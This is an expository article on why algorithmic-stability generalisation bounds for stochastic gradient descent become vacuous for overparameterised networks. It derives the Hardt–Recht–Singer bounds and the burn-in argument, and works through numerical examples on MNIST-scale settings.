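# Why stability-based generalisation bounds for SGD can be vacuous for overparameterised models, and what has been done about it

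## The generalisation gap, algorithmic stability, and what makes a bound vacuous

Algorithmic stability measures how much a trained model changes when one example in its training set changes. Learning theorists use it to bound the generalisation gap, which is a model's expected loss on new data minus its average loss on its training data. *Stability and Generalization* (Bousquet and Elisseeff, 2002) gave the idea its standard form, and *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) applied it to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which, with its variants, trains almost all neural networks. The theorems in both papers are correct, but for a large network after long training they often give a vacuous bound, meaning one that exceeds the largest possible gap.

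The setting is supervised learning. An unknown distribution D produces examples z, for instance an image together with its label, and a training set S = (z_1, …, z_n) consists of n independent draws from D. A model with parameters w has loss f(w; z) on example z. Unless stated otherwise the loss lies between 0 and 1, as an error rate does. The test loss and the training loss are

R(w) = E_z f(w; z)  and  R_S(w) = (1/n) Σ_i f(w; z_i).

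A learning algorithm A takes S and returns parameters A(S), and the generalisation gap is R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)). The gap can be estimated from a held-out test set, and Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy (2019) acknowledge in *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* that such an estimate is very good. A theorem can also explain why the gap is small.

SGD starts from some initial parameters and takes T steps. At step t it picks one training example, number i_t, and moves against the gradient of the loss on that example:

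w_{t+1} = w_t − α_t ∇f(w_t; z_{i_t}),

where α_t is the step size. It either picks the example uniformly at random each time or cycles through a random ordering of the training set. One pass over the data, n steps, is an epoch, and practitioners usually run many. Most modern networks are also overparameterised: they have enough parameters to fit the training set exactly, even if someone replaces the labels with random ones. Fitting every training example with zero error is interpolation. For an interpolating model the training loss is zero, so the gap simply is the test loss, and bounding one is exactly as hard as bounding the other.

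### Why counting parameters fails

If w were fixed before anyone looked at the data, the n losses f(w; z_i) would be independent, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, would put R_S(w) within roughly 1/√n of R(w). The trained parameters depend on the data, so the argument breaks. The classical repair is uniform convergence, which means bounding the gap for every parameter setting at once, whichever one training happens to return. With N possible settings, it holds with probability at least 1 − p that none of them has a gap above

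√( ln(N/p) / (2n) ).

Suppose a model has d parameters and each occupies 32 bits. Then N = 2^(32d) and the bound is about √(11d/n). For a million parameters and 50,000 training examples, the bound is about 15, but the generalisation gap cannot exceed 1. Reducing the bound to 1 would take 11 million examples. A finer measure of size, the VC dimension (the largest number of points that the model class can label in every possible way), does not help, because an overparameterised model can label all n training points in every possible way and so has VC dimension at least n.

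Crude counting is not the only problem with a bound that covers the whole class. Suppose we train a network with spare capacity on the real training set S plus a large set of wrongly labelled extra examples. If the network fits both, it has zero training loss on S and a very high test loss. The bound has to cover those parameters too, even though ordinary training never goes near them.

Stability seemed to avoid this problem because it concerns only the parameters that the algorithm returns. Bousquet and Elisseeff argued that an algorithm may never explore most of its class, and that often nobody can describe the class well enough to measure its size. Their precedent was the k-nearest-neighbour rule, which labels a point by majority vote among the k closest training points. Its class has infinite VC dimension, but deleting one of n training points can change the prediction at a new point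 only if the deleted point was among the k neighbours, which happens with probability at most k/n regardless of the number of parameters.

The same 2002 paper warned that an algorithm that merely minimises training error is not stable in the paper's sense, and that a stable one has to accept a significant number of training errors. This makes the approach hard to apply to interpolating networks. Hardt and colleagues answered that SGD after a limited number of steps is not an arbitrary minimiser of the training loss, because each example has had only a limited chance to influence the result.

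### Uniform stability

Two training sets are neighbouring if they differ in exactly one example. A deterministic algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if, for every pair of neighbouring sets S and S′,

sup_z |f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z)| ≤ ε.

This definition replaces an example, whereas Bousquet and Elisseeff deleted one. A replacement is a deletion followed by an addition, so the two versions differ by at most a factor of 2. The condition does not involve D, and it must hold for all training sets and all test points, including ones that D would never produce.

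SGD makes random choices, and Elisseeff, Evgeniou and Pontil (2005), in *Stability of Randomized Learning Algorithms*, had already extended the theory to algorithms of that kind. The version that Hardt and colleagues use is

sup_z E_A[ f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z) ] ≤ ε,

with the expectation over the algorithm's own randomness. The averaging matters a great deal. A step that picks its example at random hits the replaced one with probability only 1/n, whereas the unluckiest sequence of picks would hit it every time. The definition also gives the analyst some freedom. An expected difference depends only on how each run behaves by itself, so a proof may pair the runs in any convenient way. The convenient way is to give both the same initialisation and the same random choices. These are twin runs, and the distance between their parameters after t steps is the parameter divergence δ_t.

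### The swap argument

The proof that stability bounds the expected gap is short. Let z′_1, …, z′_n be fresh examples drawn from D, and let S^(i) be S with z_i replaced by z′_i.

The example z′_i is independent of S, so it is a valid test point for A(S), and the expected test loss is E R(A(S)) = E f(A(S); z′_i) for every i.

The expected training loss is the average over i of E f(A(S); z_i). Since z_i and z′_i are independent draws from the same distribution, swapping them changes no expectation. The swap turns the training set S into S^(i) and the evaluation point z_i into z′_i, so E f(A(S); z_i) = E f(A(S^(i)); z′_i).

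Subtracting the second from the first,

E[ R(A(S)) − R_S(A(S)) ] = (1/n) Σ_i E[ f(A(S); z′_i) − f(A(S^(i)); z′_i) ].

Nothing has been bounded yet; this is an equality. On the right, both models face the same example z′_i. One of them trained on it and the other did not. So the expected generalisation gap equals the average advantage that a model gains on an example by having trained on it. Since S and S^(i) are neighbouring, uniform stability puts every term between −ε and ε, and therefore the expected gap is at most ε in absolute value. Hardt and colleagues write out the exact remainder term before they bound it. (They subtract the test loss from the training loss, which flips the sign and nothing else.)

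The bound becomes loose at that last step. The identity averages over random training sets and evaluates the loss only at the swapped example, while ε takes the worst training set and the worst test point. *Uniform Stability and Generalization Error of GD and SGD on Fixed-Point Parameters* (Shin and Park, 2026) gives a simple example where the difference is large. It runs gradient descent on the whole training set, with parameters restricted to a grid of spacing Δ and each update rounded to the grid. Each example is a 0 or a 1 and the loss is linear, −zLw, so every step depends only on the fraction of ones in the data. At a certain count of ones, adding one more changes the rounded update from zero to Δ. If two neighbouring training sets fall on either side of that change, their parameters move apart by Δ at every step. After T steps, uniform stability is therefore at least of order ΔLT,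 however large n is. But a random training set has that count with probability at most of order 1/√n, and the true generalisation gap is at most 2αL²T/√n for step size α, which goes to zero as n grows.

### Four properties of the loss

A theorem that bounds ε for SGD has to assume something about the loss as a function of the parameters. Four properties are often assumed. In their definitions, u and v are any two parameter settings and z is any example.

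- The loss is L-Lipschitz if it changes at most L times as fast as the parameters move: |f(u; z) − f(v; z)| ≤ L‖u − v‖. For a differentiable loss this caps the length of the gradient at L.
- It is β-smooth if the gradient itself changes at a limited rate: ‖∇f(u; z) − ∇f(v; z)‖ ≤ β‖u − v‖. This is a cap on curvature.
- It is convex if it never dips below its tangents: f(u; z) ≥ f(v; z) + ⟨∇f(v; z), u − v⟩.
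- It is γ-strongly convex if it curves upward away from every tangent by a definite amount: f(u; z) ≥ f(v; z) + ⟨∇f(v; z), u − v⟩ + (γ/2)‖u − v‖².

If the loss is L-Lipschitz and twin runs end at distance δ_T, their losses on any example differ by at most Lδ_T, so ε is at most L times the expected divergence. Smoothness, convexity and strong convexity govern how that divergence evolves during training. The logistic regression loss with bounded inputs is Lipschitz, smooth and convex. The loss of a network with hidden layers is generally not convex, and its L and β can be very large. A strongly convex loss cannot have a finite L on an unbounded parameter space, because its gradient grows without limit, so theorems that assume both properties restrict the parameters to a bounded region.

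### Two ways for a bound to be empty

A bound on the gap is vacuous if it is no smaller than the largest value the gap could take, which is 1 for a loss between 0 and 1. Suppose a classifier makes no errors on its training set and errs on 5% of new examples, so its gap is 0.05. A bound of 0.3 is loose but still limits the error on new examples to 30%, whereas a bound of 3 would hold even if the classifier got every new example wrong. On a balanced two-class problem, even a bound of 0.5 is uninformative for an interpolating model, because random guessing also has an error rate of 50%.

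Bousquet and Elisseeff encountered vacuous bounds with classification error, which is 0 or 1 on each example. For a deterministic classifier, the uniform stability of this loss can also only be 0 or 1. A value of 0 means that the algorithm ignores its data, and a value of 1 makes the bound vacuous. They avoided this problem by using a loss that changes gradually between 0 and 1 near the decision boundary.

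Exceeding 1 and failing to shrink as n grows are separate problems for a bound. A hypothetical bound of 1,000,000/n equals 20 at 50,000 examples, which is vacuous, but falls to 0.01 at 100 million. A constant bound of 0.3 is never vacuous by the definition, but it cannot be used to explain why more data helps. Bounds for SGD can easily have this second problem. If a bound is proportional to T/n and the number of epochs is fixed, T grows in proportion to n and the bound stays constant.

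### From the average to one training set

The swap argument controls the gap on average over training sets, and a practitioner has just one. The cheap way to get a guarantee for that one is Markov's inequality, which Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling High-Probability Generalization in Decentralized SGD*, describe as the usual route for a distributed form of SGD. It turns ε into ε/p with probability 1 − p, so 99% confidence costs a factor of 100. (Strictly it needs a bound on the expected absolute gap, which the swap does not supply.)

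Bousquet and Elisseeff did better by asking how far the gap can move when one training example changes. The test loss moves by at most ε. The training loss moves by at most ε, plus 1/n for the changed example itself. McDiarmid's inequality, which controls functions that no single input can move by much, then gives, with probability at least 1 − p,

gap ≤ ε + (2nε + 1) √( ln(1/p) / (2n) ).

The bound now depends only mildly on p, but ε is multiplied by about √n. Once ε reaches 1/√n, the bound gives no useful guarantee, even though the expected gap is then small.

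*Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2018) showed that this loss was an artefact of the proof by establishing a bound of order √((ε + 1/n) log(1/p)). *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate* (Feldman and Vondrák, 2019) made the dependence on ε linear up to logarithms, and gave the first high-probability bounds of nearly optimal rate for SGD over several epochs on convex problems. Bousquet and colleagues then shortened the proof, cut the stability term to ε log n log(1/p), and explained where the √n had come from. Up to a small error, n times the gap is a sum of n terms, one per example. The i-th term takes a model that was not trained on z_i and compares its loss on z_i with its test loss. The correlation between any two terms is at most of order ε². The 2002 argument did not use this fact, so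 it would have given the same bound even if all n terms were copies of a single random variable.

The remaining log n came from splitting the data into blocks, halving repeatedly, and paying the same price at each of the log n levels. In August 2026 Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen (2026), in *Logarithmic-Free Moment and Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, avoided the levels altogether and proved that with probability at least 1 − p

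|gap| ≤ e [ 33 ε ln(e²/p) + √( (2/n) ln(e²/p) ) ].

The first and last of these results have explicit constants, so we can put numbers into them. The table gives the resulting bounds on the gap at 99% confidence for a loss between 0 and 1.

| ε | Bousquet and Elisseeff, n = 50,000 | Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, n = 50,000 | Bousquet and Elisseeff, n = 5 million | Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, n = 5 million |
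|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.075 | 0.10 | 0.68 | 0.064 |
| 0.001 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 6.8 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 6.8 | 6.0 | 68 | 5.9 |

With millions of examples, the new theorem is far stronger. With 50,000, the two theorems give about the same bound, and at ε = 0.01 both bounds are vacuous, although the expected gap is at most one percentage point. At 99% confidence the new theorem multiplies ε by roughly 590, though better constants would presumably lower that figure.

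These theorems assume that the algorithm is deterministic, or stable for each fixed random seed, but SGD need not be stable for every seed. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026), a November follow-up, relaxes this assumption. If the squared change in loss, averaged over seeds, stays below ε², the logarithm-free rate holds for the root-mean-square generalisation gap over seeds, with high probability over the training set.

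Little can be gained by further improving the conversion from stability to a generalisation bound. *A Tight Lower Bound for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Liu and Lu, 2020) constructs stable algorithms whose gap is of order ε + 1/√n with constant probability. *The Sharp Tail of Uniform Stability* (Dewasurendra, 2026) settles the dependence on confidence with a single ε-stable regression learner. For every p down to an exponentially small value, its gap reaches a constant times ε log(1/p) + √(log(1/p)/n), capped at the loss range, with probability at least p. The learner is contrived, with a number of features typically exponential in n, but uniform stability places no limit on the number of features. So any theorem that uses only ε, n and the range of the loss must keep the term ε log(1/p), and if ε is already vacuous, the resulting bound is too. A better guarantee for a particular network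 requires a smaller ε or information that ε doesn't capture, such as the data or the curvature of the loss along the training path.

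## How the standard stability bound for SGD is derived

Hardt and colleagues bound ε for SGD by comparing two runs that make the same random choices on data sets differing in one example. The runs stay identical until they first use the differing example, after which they can drift apart. Since ε is at most L E[δ_T], the proof only has to bound how much δ_t, the distance between the two runs' parameters, can grow at each step.

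### One step of the twin runs

A step on example z moves the parameters from w to G(w) = w − α_t∇f(w; z), and its effect on δ_t depends on z.

With probability 1 − 1/n, the step uses a shared example. Both runs then apply the same map G, but to different points, so their gradients can differ and the distance between them can change. The expansion factor η_t is the largest factor by which G can multiply a distance, so ‖G(u) − G(v)‖ ≤ η_t‖u − v‖ for all u and v. Hence δ_{t+1} ≤ η_tδ_t.

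With probability 1/n, the step uses the differing example, so the two runs apply different maps. Gradient norms are at most L, so each run moves by at most α_tL. In the worst case they move in opposite directions, which gives δ_{t+1} ≤ δ_t + 2α_tL. If η_t is below 1, a tighter bound holds, because applying the first run's map to both points leaves them at most η_tδ_t apart, and switching the second point to its own run's map shifts its result by at most 2α_tL. This gives δ_{t+1} ≤ η_tδ_t + 2α_tL.

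In both cases the distance is at most η_tδ_t, plus 2α_tL if the step used the differing example. Averaging over the choice of example gives the recursion

E δ_{t+1} ≤ η_t E δ_t + 2α_tL/n.

The runs start together, so δ_0 = 0, and unrolling the recursion over T steps gives

E δ_T ≤ (2L/n) Σ_t α_t · η_{t+1} η_{t+2} ⋯ η_T.

Each term is the average kick at step t multiplied by the expansion factors of all later steps. The sum is the same if SGD cycles through the examples in a random order, because each step still has a 1/n chance of using the differing example. The bound shrinks with more data because each average kick contains a factor of 1/n. The expansion factors do not depend on n, and they determine whether the bound is useful.

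### Contraction and expansion in a one-parameter model

In a model with one parameter w and the loss f(w; z) = (h/2)w² − zw, the curvature h is the same for every example. The gradient is hw − z, so a step of size α replaces w by (1 − αh)w + αz. When the twin runs step on the same example, the difference between their parameters is multiplied by 1 − αh, whatever z is. A step on the differing example also adds α times the difference between the two values of z. *Stability of SGD* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) uses many-dimensional quadratics of this kind because the recursion then holds with equality.

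The first data set is (4, 0, 1) and the second is (4, 0, 3), so they differ in the third example. Both runs start at w = 0 with step size 0.5 and draw the same random sequence of examples, 1, 3, 2, 1, 2. The table gives the two parameters and the distance between them for curvature h = 1 and h = −1.

| Step | Example | w and w′, h = 1 | δ, h = 1 | w and w′, h = −1 | δ, h = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
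| 1 | 1 (shared) | 2 and 2 | 0 | 2 and 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 (differing) | 1.5 and 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 and 4.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 (shared) | 0.75 and 1.25 | 0.5 | 5.25 and 6.75 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 1 (shared) | 2.375 and 2.625 | 0.25 | 9.875 and 12.125 | 2.25 |
| 5 | 2 (shared) | 1.1875 and 1.3125 | 0.125 | 14.8125 and 18.1875 | 3.375 |

In both cases, step 2 adds a gap of 1 between the two runs. With positive curvature, each shared step halves the gap because both runs are moving towards the same minimum. With negative curvature, each shared step multiplies the gap by 1.5 because both runs are moving away from a maximum, and the run further from it moves faster. After twenty shared steps, the gap would be about one millionth with positive curvature and about 3,300 with negative curvature.

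In the valley, the expected distance settles at 2/3, which is the difference in z divided by hn. This limit doesn't depend on the step size, because a larger step adds more distance when SGD draws the differing example but also shrinks the existing distance faster. On the hill, the expected distance is (2/3)(1.5^T − 1), which grows exponentially with T.

Even with positive curvature, the runs can move apart if the steps are too long. With h = 1 and α = 3, the multiplier 1 − αh is −2, so each step overshoots the minimum and doubles the distance between the runs. The distance does not grow as long as α ≤ 2/h.

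### The expansion factor in general

A network has many parameters and a curvature that varies from place to place, so the general argument needs the properties of the loss defined earlier. If the loss is only β-smooth, the two gradients differ by at most β‖u − v‖, and the triangle inequality gives

‖G(u) − G(v)‖ ≤ ‖u − v‖ + α‖∇f(u) − ∇f(v)‖ ≤ (1 + αβ)‖u − v‖.

The factor 1 + αβ is the hilltop with the steepest permitted curvature, h = −β.

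Convexity excludes hilltops. Write d = u − v and g = ∇f(u) − ∇f(v). For a convex β-smooth loss, a standard inequality states that ⟨g, d⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/β, meaning that the gradients always differ in a direction that brings the points together. Expanding the square,

‖d − αg‖² = ‖d‖² − 2α⟨g, d⟩ + α²‖g‖² ≤ ‖d‖² − α(2/β − α)‖g‖².

For α ≤ 2/β the last term can only reduce the distance, so the expansion factor is 1.

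If the loss is also γ-strongly convex, its curvature is at least γ in every direction, and for α ≤ 1/β the factor falls to 1 − αγ, as in the valley above. The short derivation by Hardt and colleagues uses a general lemma that gives only 1 − αγ/2 for some step sizes. Their inequality gives the full 1 − αγ if one keeps a term they drop and uses the fact that the gradients differ by at least γ‖d‖.

The derivation needs smoothness even when the loss is convex. For example, f(w) = |w| is convex but has a kink at zero. If the twin runs are at 0.01 and −0.01, a shared step of size 0.1 moves them to −0.09 and 0.09, nine times as far apart. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) gives sharp upper and lower bounds for such losses. Kinks matter for neural networks because the popular rectified linear unit, which outputs the larger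 of its input and zero, has one.

### The convex and strongly convex theorems

For a convex, β-smooth, L-Lipschitz loss and step sizes α_t ≤ 2/β, every expansion factor is 1. The kicks simply add up to E δ_T ≤ (2L/n) Σ_t α_t. Another factor of L turns the distance into a difference in loss:

ε ≤ (2L²/n) Σ_t α_t.

With a constant step size α, the bound is 2αL²T/n, or 2αL² times the number of epochs. One factor of L limits how far an update on the differing example can push the two runs' parameters apart, and the other limits how much the loss changes as a result. If SGD returns the average of all its iterates instead of the last one, the bound falls by about half, because a late update on that example affects only the few iterates that come after it.

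Strong convexity removes the dependence on T. The recursion becomes E δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − αγ) E δ_t + 2αL/n, and the geometric series 1 + (1 − αγ) + (1 − αγ)² + ⋯ never exceeds 1/(αγ). So E δ_T ≤ 2L/(γn), and

ε ≤ 2L²/(γn)

for any number of steps. As in the quadratic example, α cancels. A decaying schedule α_t = 1/(γt) gives nearly the same result, (2L² + βρ)/(γn), where ρ is the largest possible loss.

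To keep L finite, SGD in this theorem projects the parameters back onto a bounded convex set after every step. The projection never moves two points further apart, so the argument still holds. Strong convexity usually comes from adding a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to a convex loss. If the original loss is nonnegative and equals 1 at w = 0, the minimiser lies within distance √(2/μ) of the origin, so the set can be a ball of that radius centred there. The bound is then 2L²/(μn), with L measured on the penalised loss inside the ball. A smaller μ changes the training objective less but gives a weaker guarantee.

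### Without convexity, the step sizes have to shrink

The loss of a network with hidden layers is not convex, so the only general expansion factor is 1 + α_tβ. Since 1 + x ≤ e^x, the steps after step t can multiply a kick by at most

exp(β(α_{t+1} + α_{t+2} + ⋯ + α_T)).

The bound grows exponentially in the sum of the step sizes. With a constant step size α, this sum is proportional to T, and the recursion gives E δ_T ≤ (2L/(βn))((1 + αβ)^T − 1), which is exponential in the number of steps. Steps that shrink like 1/√t still have a sum of order √T, so the bound grows like e raised to a multiple of √T. For the bound to stay polynomial in T, the sum can grow only like log T. Steps of size c/t achieve this because 1/(t+1) + ⋯ + 1/T ≤ ln(T/t). A difference introduced at step t then grows by a factor of at most (T/t)^{βc} by step T.

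Even then, adding up all the perturbations gives a bound of order T^{βc}/n, which for βc = 2 is of order n after a single epoch. Hardt and colleagues get a much tighter bound by taking into account when the perturbations occur.

### The burn-in argument

The differing example separates the two runs much more if it is sampled early. Sampling it at step t adds at most 2cL/t to the gap between the runs, and later steps multiply that addition by at most (T/t)^{βc}, so its contribution to the final gap is at most proportional to 1/t^{1+βc}. In the hilltop example with h = −1 and step sizes 0.5/t, runs that sample the differing example only at step 2 are about 3.0 apart after 100 steps. If they sample it only at step 50, they end up about 0.028 apart.

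An early meeting is rare, however. The chance that SGD uses the differing example at least once in its first t_0 steps is at most t_0/n. When that does happen, the parameters may end up very far apart, but a loss between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1 between the two runs. So Hardt and colleagues stop tracking the distance in those cases and charge them the maximum. For every t_0 up to n and every test point z,

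E|f(w_T; z) − f(w′_T; z)| ≤ t_0/n + L · E[δ_T | δ_{t_0} = 0].

They call the stretch before the first meeting the burn-in period. The second term covers runs that were still identical after t_0 steps, so the recursion starts at t_0 and only the smaller, later kicks enter:

E[δ_T | δ_{t_0} = 0] ≤ (2cL/n) Σ_{t>t_0} (1/t)(T/t)^{βc} ≤ (2L/(βn)) (T/t_0)^{βc}.

Hardt and colleagues have n − 1 in place of n in the last expression, because they keep track of the fact that a step on the differing example does not expand the existing distance. (Under a random ordering there is one more small correction: if the differing example was not among the first t_0, its chance of coming next is 1/(n − t_0), which is slightly more than 1/n.)

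It remains to choose t_0, which appears only in the analysis and has no effect on training. A larger t_0 writes off more runs, and a smaller one lets in larger kicks. Setting the derivative of the sum to zero, and ignoring the difference between n and n − 1, gives

t_0 = (2cL²)^{1/(βc+1)} T^{βc/(βc+1)}.

At this value the second term is 1/(βc) times the first, so the total is (1 + 1/(βc)) t_0/n. That is the theorem. For a β-smooth, L-Lipschitz loss between 0 and 1, and non-increasing step sizes α_t ≤ c/t,

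ε ≤ [(1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)] · (2cL²)^{1/(βc+1)} · T^{βc/(βc+1)}.

The burn-in argument replaces the exponent βc with βc/(βc + 1), which is always below 1. It is 0.09 for βc = 0.1, 0.5 for βc = 1 and 0.91 for βc = 10. If the number of epochs stays fixed as the data set grows, the bound shrinks like n^{−1/(βc+1)}. Hardt and colleagues therefore concluded that a non-convex model can train for several epochs and still have a generalisation gap that tends to zero. The rate can be very slow, however, and at βc = 10, halving the bound takes about 2,000 times as much data.

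The condition α_t ≤ c/t is the weak point. In the paper's published ICML reviews, one reviewer objected that these may not be the step sizes people use in practice, and another remarked that c is a free parameter that should be tuned. Lowering c reduces the exponent, but it also shortens every step, and the theorem does not guarantee that the training loss still falls.

The theorem covers a constant step size α if we set c = αT, the smallest value that satisfies α ≤ c/t at every step. After long training, βc = αβT is large, so the exponent is close to 1 and the bound is roughly T/n. This is the crude estimate t_0/n, with t_0 close to T, of the chance that SGD has sampled the differing example. The bound is therefore vacuous from about the first epoch onwards.

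The proof above treats every early use of the differing example as equally harmful, which looks wasteful. Zhang and colleagues tried to improve on it by averaging over the step at which the runs first use that example. In their 2022 version, they state that step sizes a/(βt) give ε ≤ 16L²T^a/n^{1+a} for T > n. This would improve on the theorem above whenever T^{a/(1+a)} ≤ n, but it cannot be right as stated. A counterexample is the linear loss zLw, with z equal to 1 or −1, which is β-smooth for every β. If a = β, the step size is 1/t, and each use of the differing example moves the runs exactly 2L/t further apart, so ε is at least 2L² ln(T)/n. Just after one epoch the claimed bound is about 16L²/n, which is smaller than this once n exceeds about 3,000. The 2021 proof for random orderings shows how the error can arise. It takes runs that used the example at exactly step t and applies to them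 a bound that averages over whether they will use it later. Those runs are certain to be pushed apart by the example, so that term should not carry the factor 1/n.

### Why full-batch gradient descent has no burn-in

Full-batch gradient descent averages the gradients of all n examples at every step, so the example that differs between the two training sets affects the updates from the first step, with weight 1/n. The distance between the two runs' parameters satisfies δ_{t+1} ≤ (1 + α_tβ)δ_t + 2α_tL/n, the same recursion that SGD satisfies on average. For convex losses, the bound is 2αL²T/n, the same as for SGD.

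For non-convex losses, the proof relies heavily on SGD choosing its examples at random. A few runs meet the differing example early and diverge a lot, while the others stay identical for a long time. The burn-in argument works because those few runs are rare. Gradient descent makes no random choices, so the expectation in the definition of ε has nothing to average over and the argument does not apply. If training starts near a local maximum of the loss and the replaced example changes the slope very slightly, gradient descent with αβ = 0.1 can amplify the initial gap by a factor of 50,000 in about 114 steps. That is enough to cancel the factor 1/n when n = 50,000, and the two runs can end in different minima. Hardt and colleagues report that they could not prove any reasonable form of stability for gradient descent on non-convex losses. With step sizes c/t, the recursion still gives a bound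 of order T^{βc}/n, which is useful only when βc is small.

### Weight decay, clipping and dropout

The recursion suggests that reducing either the expansion factor or the divergence added when SGD samples the differing example would make SGD more stable. Hardt and colleagues concluded that several common training practices do one or the other.

Weight decay multiplies the parameters by 1 − αμ at every step, which is equivalent to adding the penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss. This shrinkage also pulls the twin runs together, so the expansion factor becomes 1 + α(β − μ), and β − μ replaces β in the theorems. If βc = 1, for instance, weight decay with μ = β/2 lowers the exponent of T from 1/2 to 1/3. If μ exceeds β, every shared step brings the runs closer together, even though the original loss is not convex. But the benefit depends on μ relative to β, so an ordinary amount of weight decay changes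 the exponent very little when β is large.

Gradient clipping limits the length of each gradient to some threshold C. Hardt and colleagues reason that C can then take the place of L. Strictly, it replaces only the L that limits the kicks. The L that converts distance into loss is a property of the loss itself, so L² becomes CL. A reviewer for ICML also doubted that a clipped update keeps the expansion factor 1 + αβ, and the answer depends on the kind of clipping:

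- Scaling a long gradient down to length C keeps the factor. Such scaling projects the gradient onto a ball, and a projection cannot increase the difference between two gradients.
- Discarding examples with long gradients does not keep it. If one run's gradient is just above the threshold and the other's is just below, only one run moves, and their distance can grow by αC however close they were.

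For convex losses, the expansion factor of 1 can fail to hold even when clipping only rescales the gradient, because in two or more dimensions the clipped gradient need not be the gradient of any convex function.

Dropout randomly switches off part of a network at each training step. Hardt and colleagues model it as an operation that sets some coordinates of the gradient to zero and multiplies its expected length by s < 1, so that sL replaces L in the bound on how far the differing example pushes the twin runs apart. The same reviewer questioned whether this is realistic and asked whether the runs use the same random masks. If each run draws its own, a shared example can also push them apart, and the argument fails. The proof can use the same masks for both runs because the definition of stability allows any pairing of their randomness, and for non-convex losses the factor 1 + αβ then still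 holds. Whether the model is realistic is harder to settle, because in actual dropout the switched-off units also change the gradients of the remaining weights, and those gradients need not get shorter.

Hardt and colleagues left the stability of SGD with momentum as an open question. A momentum method adds part of the previous movement to each new step, so two runs with equal parameters can still separate if their previous movements differed. In *A Unified Lyapunov-IQC Framework for Uniform Stability*, Li and Daescu (2026) start from the same twin runs and two cases, but they have to track differences in both the parameters and the previous movements. They consider only strongly convex losses.

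## What the bound gives for a real network, and why a better proof does not help

### Convex losses

With a constant step size α, the convex bound after E epochs is 2L²αE. For L = 1 and α = 0.1, it reaches 1 after five epochs and 20 after a hundred, regardless of the size of the training set.

L = 1 is optimistic even for a linear model. In logistic regression the gradient can be as long as the input vector. MNIST, a dataset with 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, has inputs of length about 9 when pixel values run from 0 to 1. That makes L² about 81 and the bound about 16 per epoch. Rescaling the images to length 1 reduces L to 1, but SGD then needs a step size 81 times as large to follow the same path, so L²α doesn't change.

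The bound depends on training only through the sum of the step sizes, so shorter steps help only if they reduce that sum. The textbook step size for a single pass is of order 1/√n, which is 0.004 for 60,000 examples. With L = 1, the bound then takes about 122 epochs to reach 1, and the step sizes over those epochs add up to the same total as five epochs at 0.1.

The strongly convex bound, 2L²/(γn), is more useful. Suppose the original loss has L = 1 and we add a penalty (μ/2)‖w‖² with μ = 0.0005, a common strength for weight decay. The ball that contains the minimiser has radius 63, the penalty raises L to 1.03, and for n = 60,000 the bound is 0.07 after any number of epochs. With μ = 0.00001 the bound is 3.4. A linear classifier with a reasonable penalty therefore gets a useful guarantee, but a network with hidden layers does not, because its original loss isn't convex.

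### Non-convex losses with a constant step size

Without convexity, the plain recursion gives

ε ≤ (2L²/(βn)) ((1 + αβ)^T − 1).

If L = 1, β = 10, α = 0.1 and n = 60,000, then αβ = 1, so each step can double the distance between the twin runs, and the bound after T steps is (2^T − 1)/300,000. It is 0.87 after 18 steps and 1.75 after 19. With a thousand times as much data, the bound passes 1 at the 29th step.

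That figure makes the theory look worse than it is, because the burn-in argument caps ε at the chance that SGD has used the differing example, which is at most 19/60,000 after 19 steps. The cap relies only on the fact that a model can't have memorised an example it hasn't seen. Under a random ordering, it reaches 1 at the end of the first epoch. If SGD picks each example independently, the chance of having used the differing one is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^T, which is about 0.63 after one epoch and 0.95 after three. A bound of 0.95 is below 1, but it is still higher than the 0.9 error rate of guessing at random among ten digits.

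### Constants measured on a small network

The theorem of Hardt and colleagues for steps c/t can give a better bound, whose value depends on L and β. Kuzborskij and Lampert (2018) estimated both constants in *Data-Dependent Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent* while testing a bound of their own. They trained a network on MNIST with three convolutional layers and a fully connected layer of 16 units, about 18,000 parameters. They estimated L as 78.72, the largest gradient norm during training, and β as 1692.28, the largest curvature. They used c = 0.001.

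For one epoch with n = T = 60,000, the arithmetic goes as follows.

- βc = 1692.28 × 0.001 = 1.692, so the exponents 1/(βc + 1) and βc/(βc + 1) are 0.3714 and 0.6286.
- 2cL² = 0.002 × 78.72² = 12.39, and 12.39^0.3714 = 2.547.
- T^0.6286 = 1,008, so the burn-in period is t_0 = 2.547 × 1,008 ≈ 2,567 steps.
- The bound is (1 + 1/1.692) × 2,567/59,999 ≈ 0.068.

This is a real guarantee for a network, if the constants are right. Training for 100 epochs multiplies T by 100 and the bound by 100^0.6286 ≈ 18.1, which brings it to 1.23. The bound passes 1 at about the 72nd epoch. More data lowers it only slowly. Reducing the 100-epoch bound to 0.05 would take about 5,600 times as many examples, or some 330 million images.

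The bound of 0.068 covers very little training. Step sizes of 0.001/t add up to 0.012 over the first epoch and 0.016 over a hundred epochs. An ordinary step size for SGD is 0.1, so a hundred epochs on this schedule amount to less than a sixth of one ordinary step. Even if every gradient had the maximum length and pointed in the same direction, the parameters would move a distance of 1.3, an average change of less than 0.01 per parameter.

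The next table varies c and keeps everything else fixed.

| c | Sum of step sizes over 100 epochs | Bound after 1 epoch | After 10 epochs | After 100 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0016 | 0.0007 | 0.0009 | 0.0013 |
| 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.068 | 0.29 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.75 | 6.6 | 58 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.98 | 9.7 | 96 |

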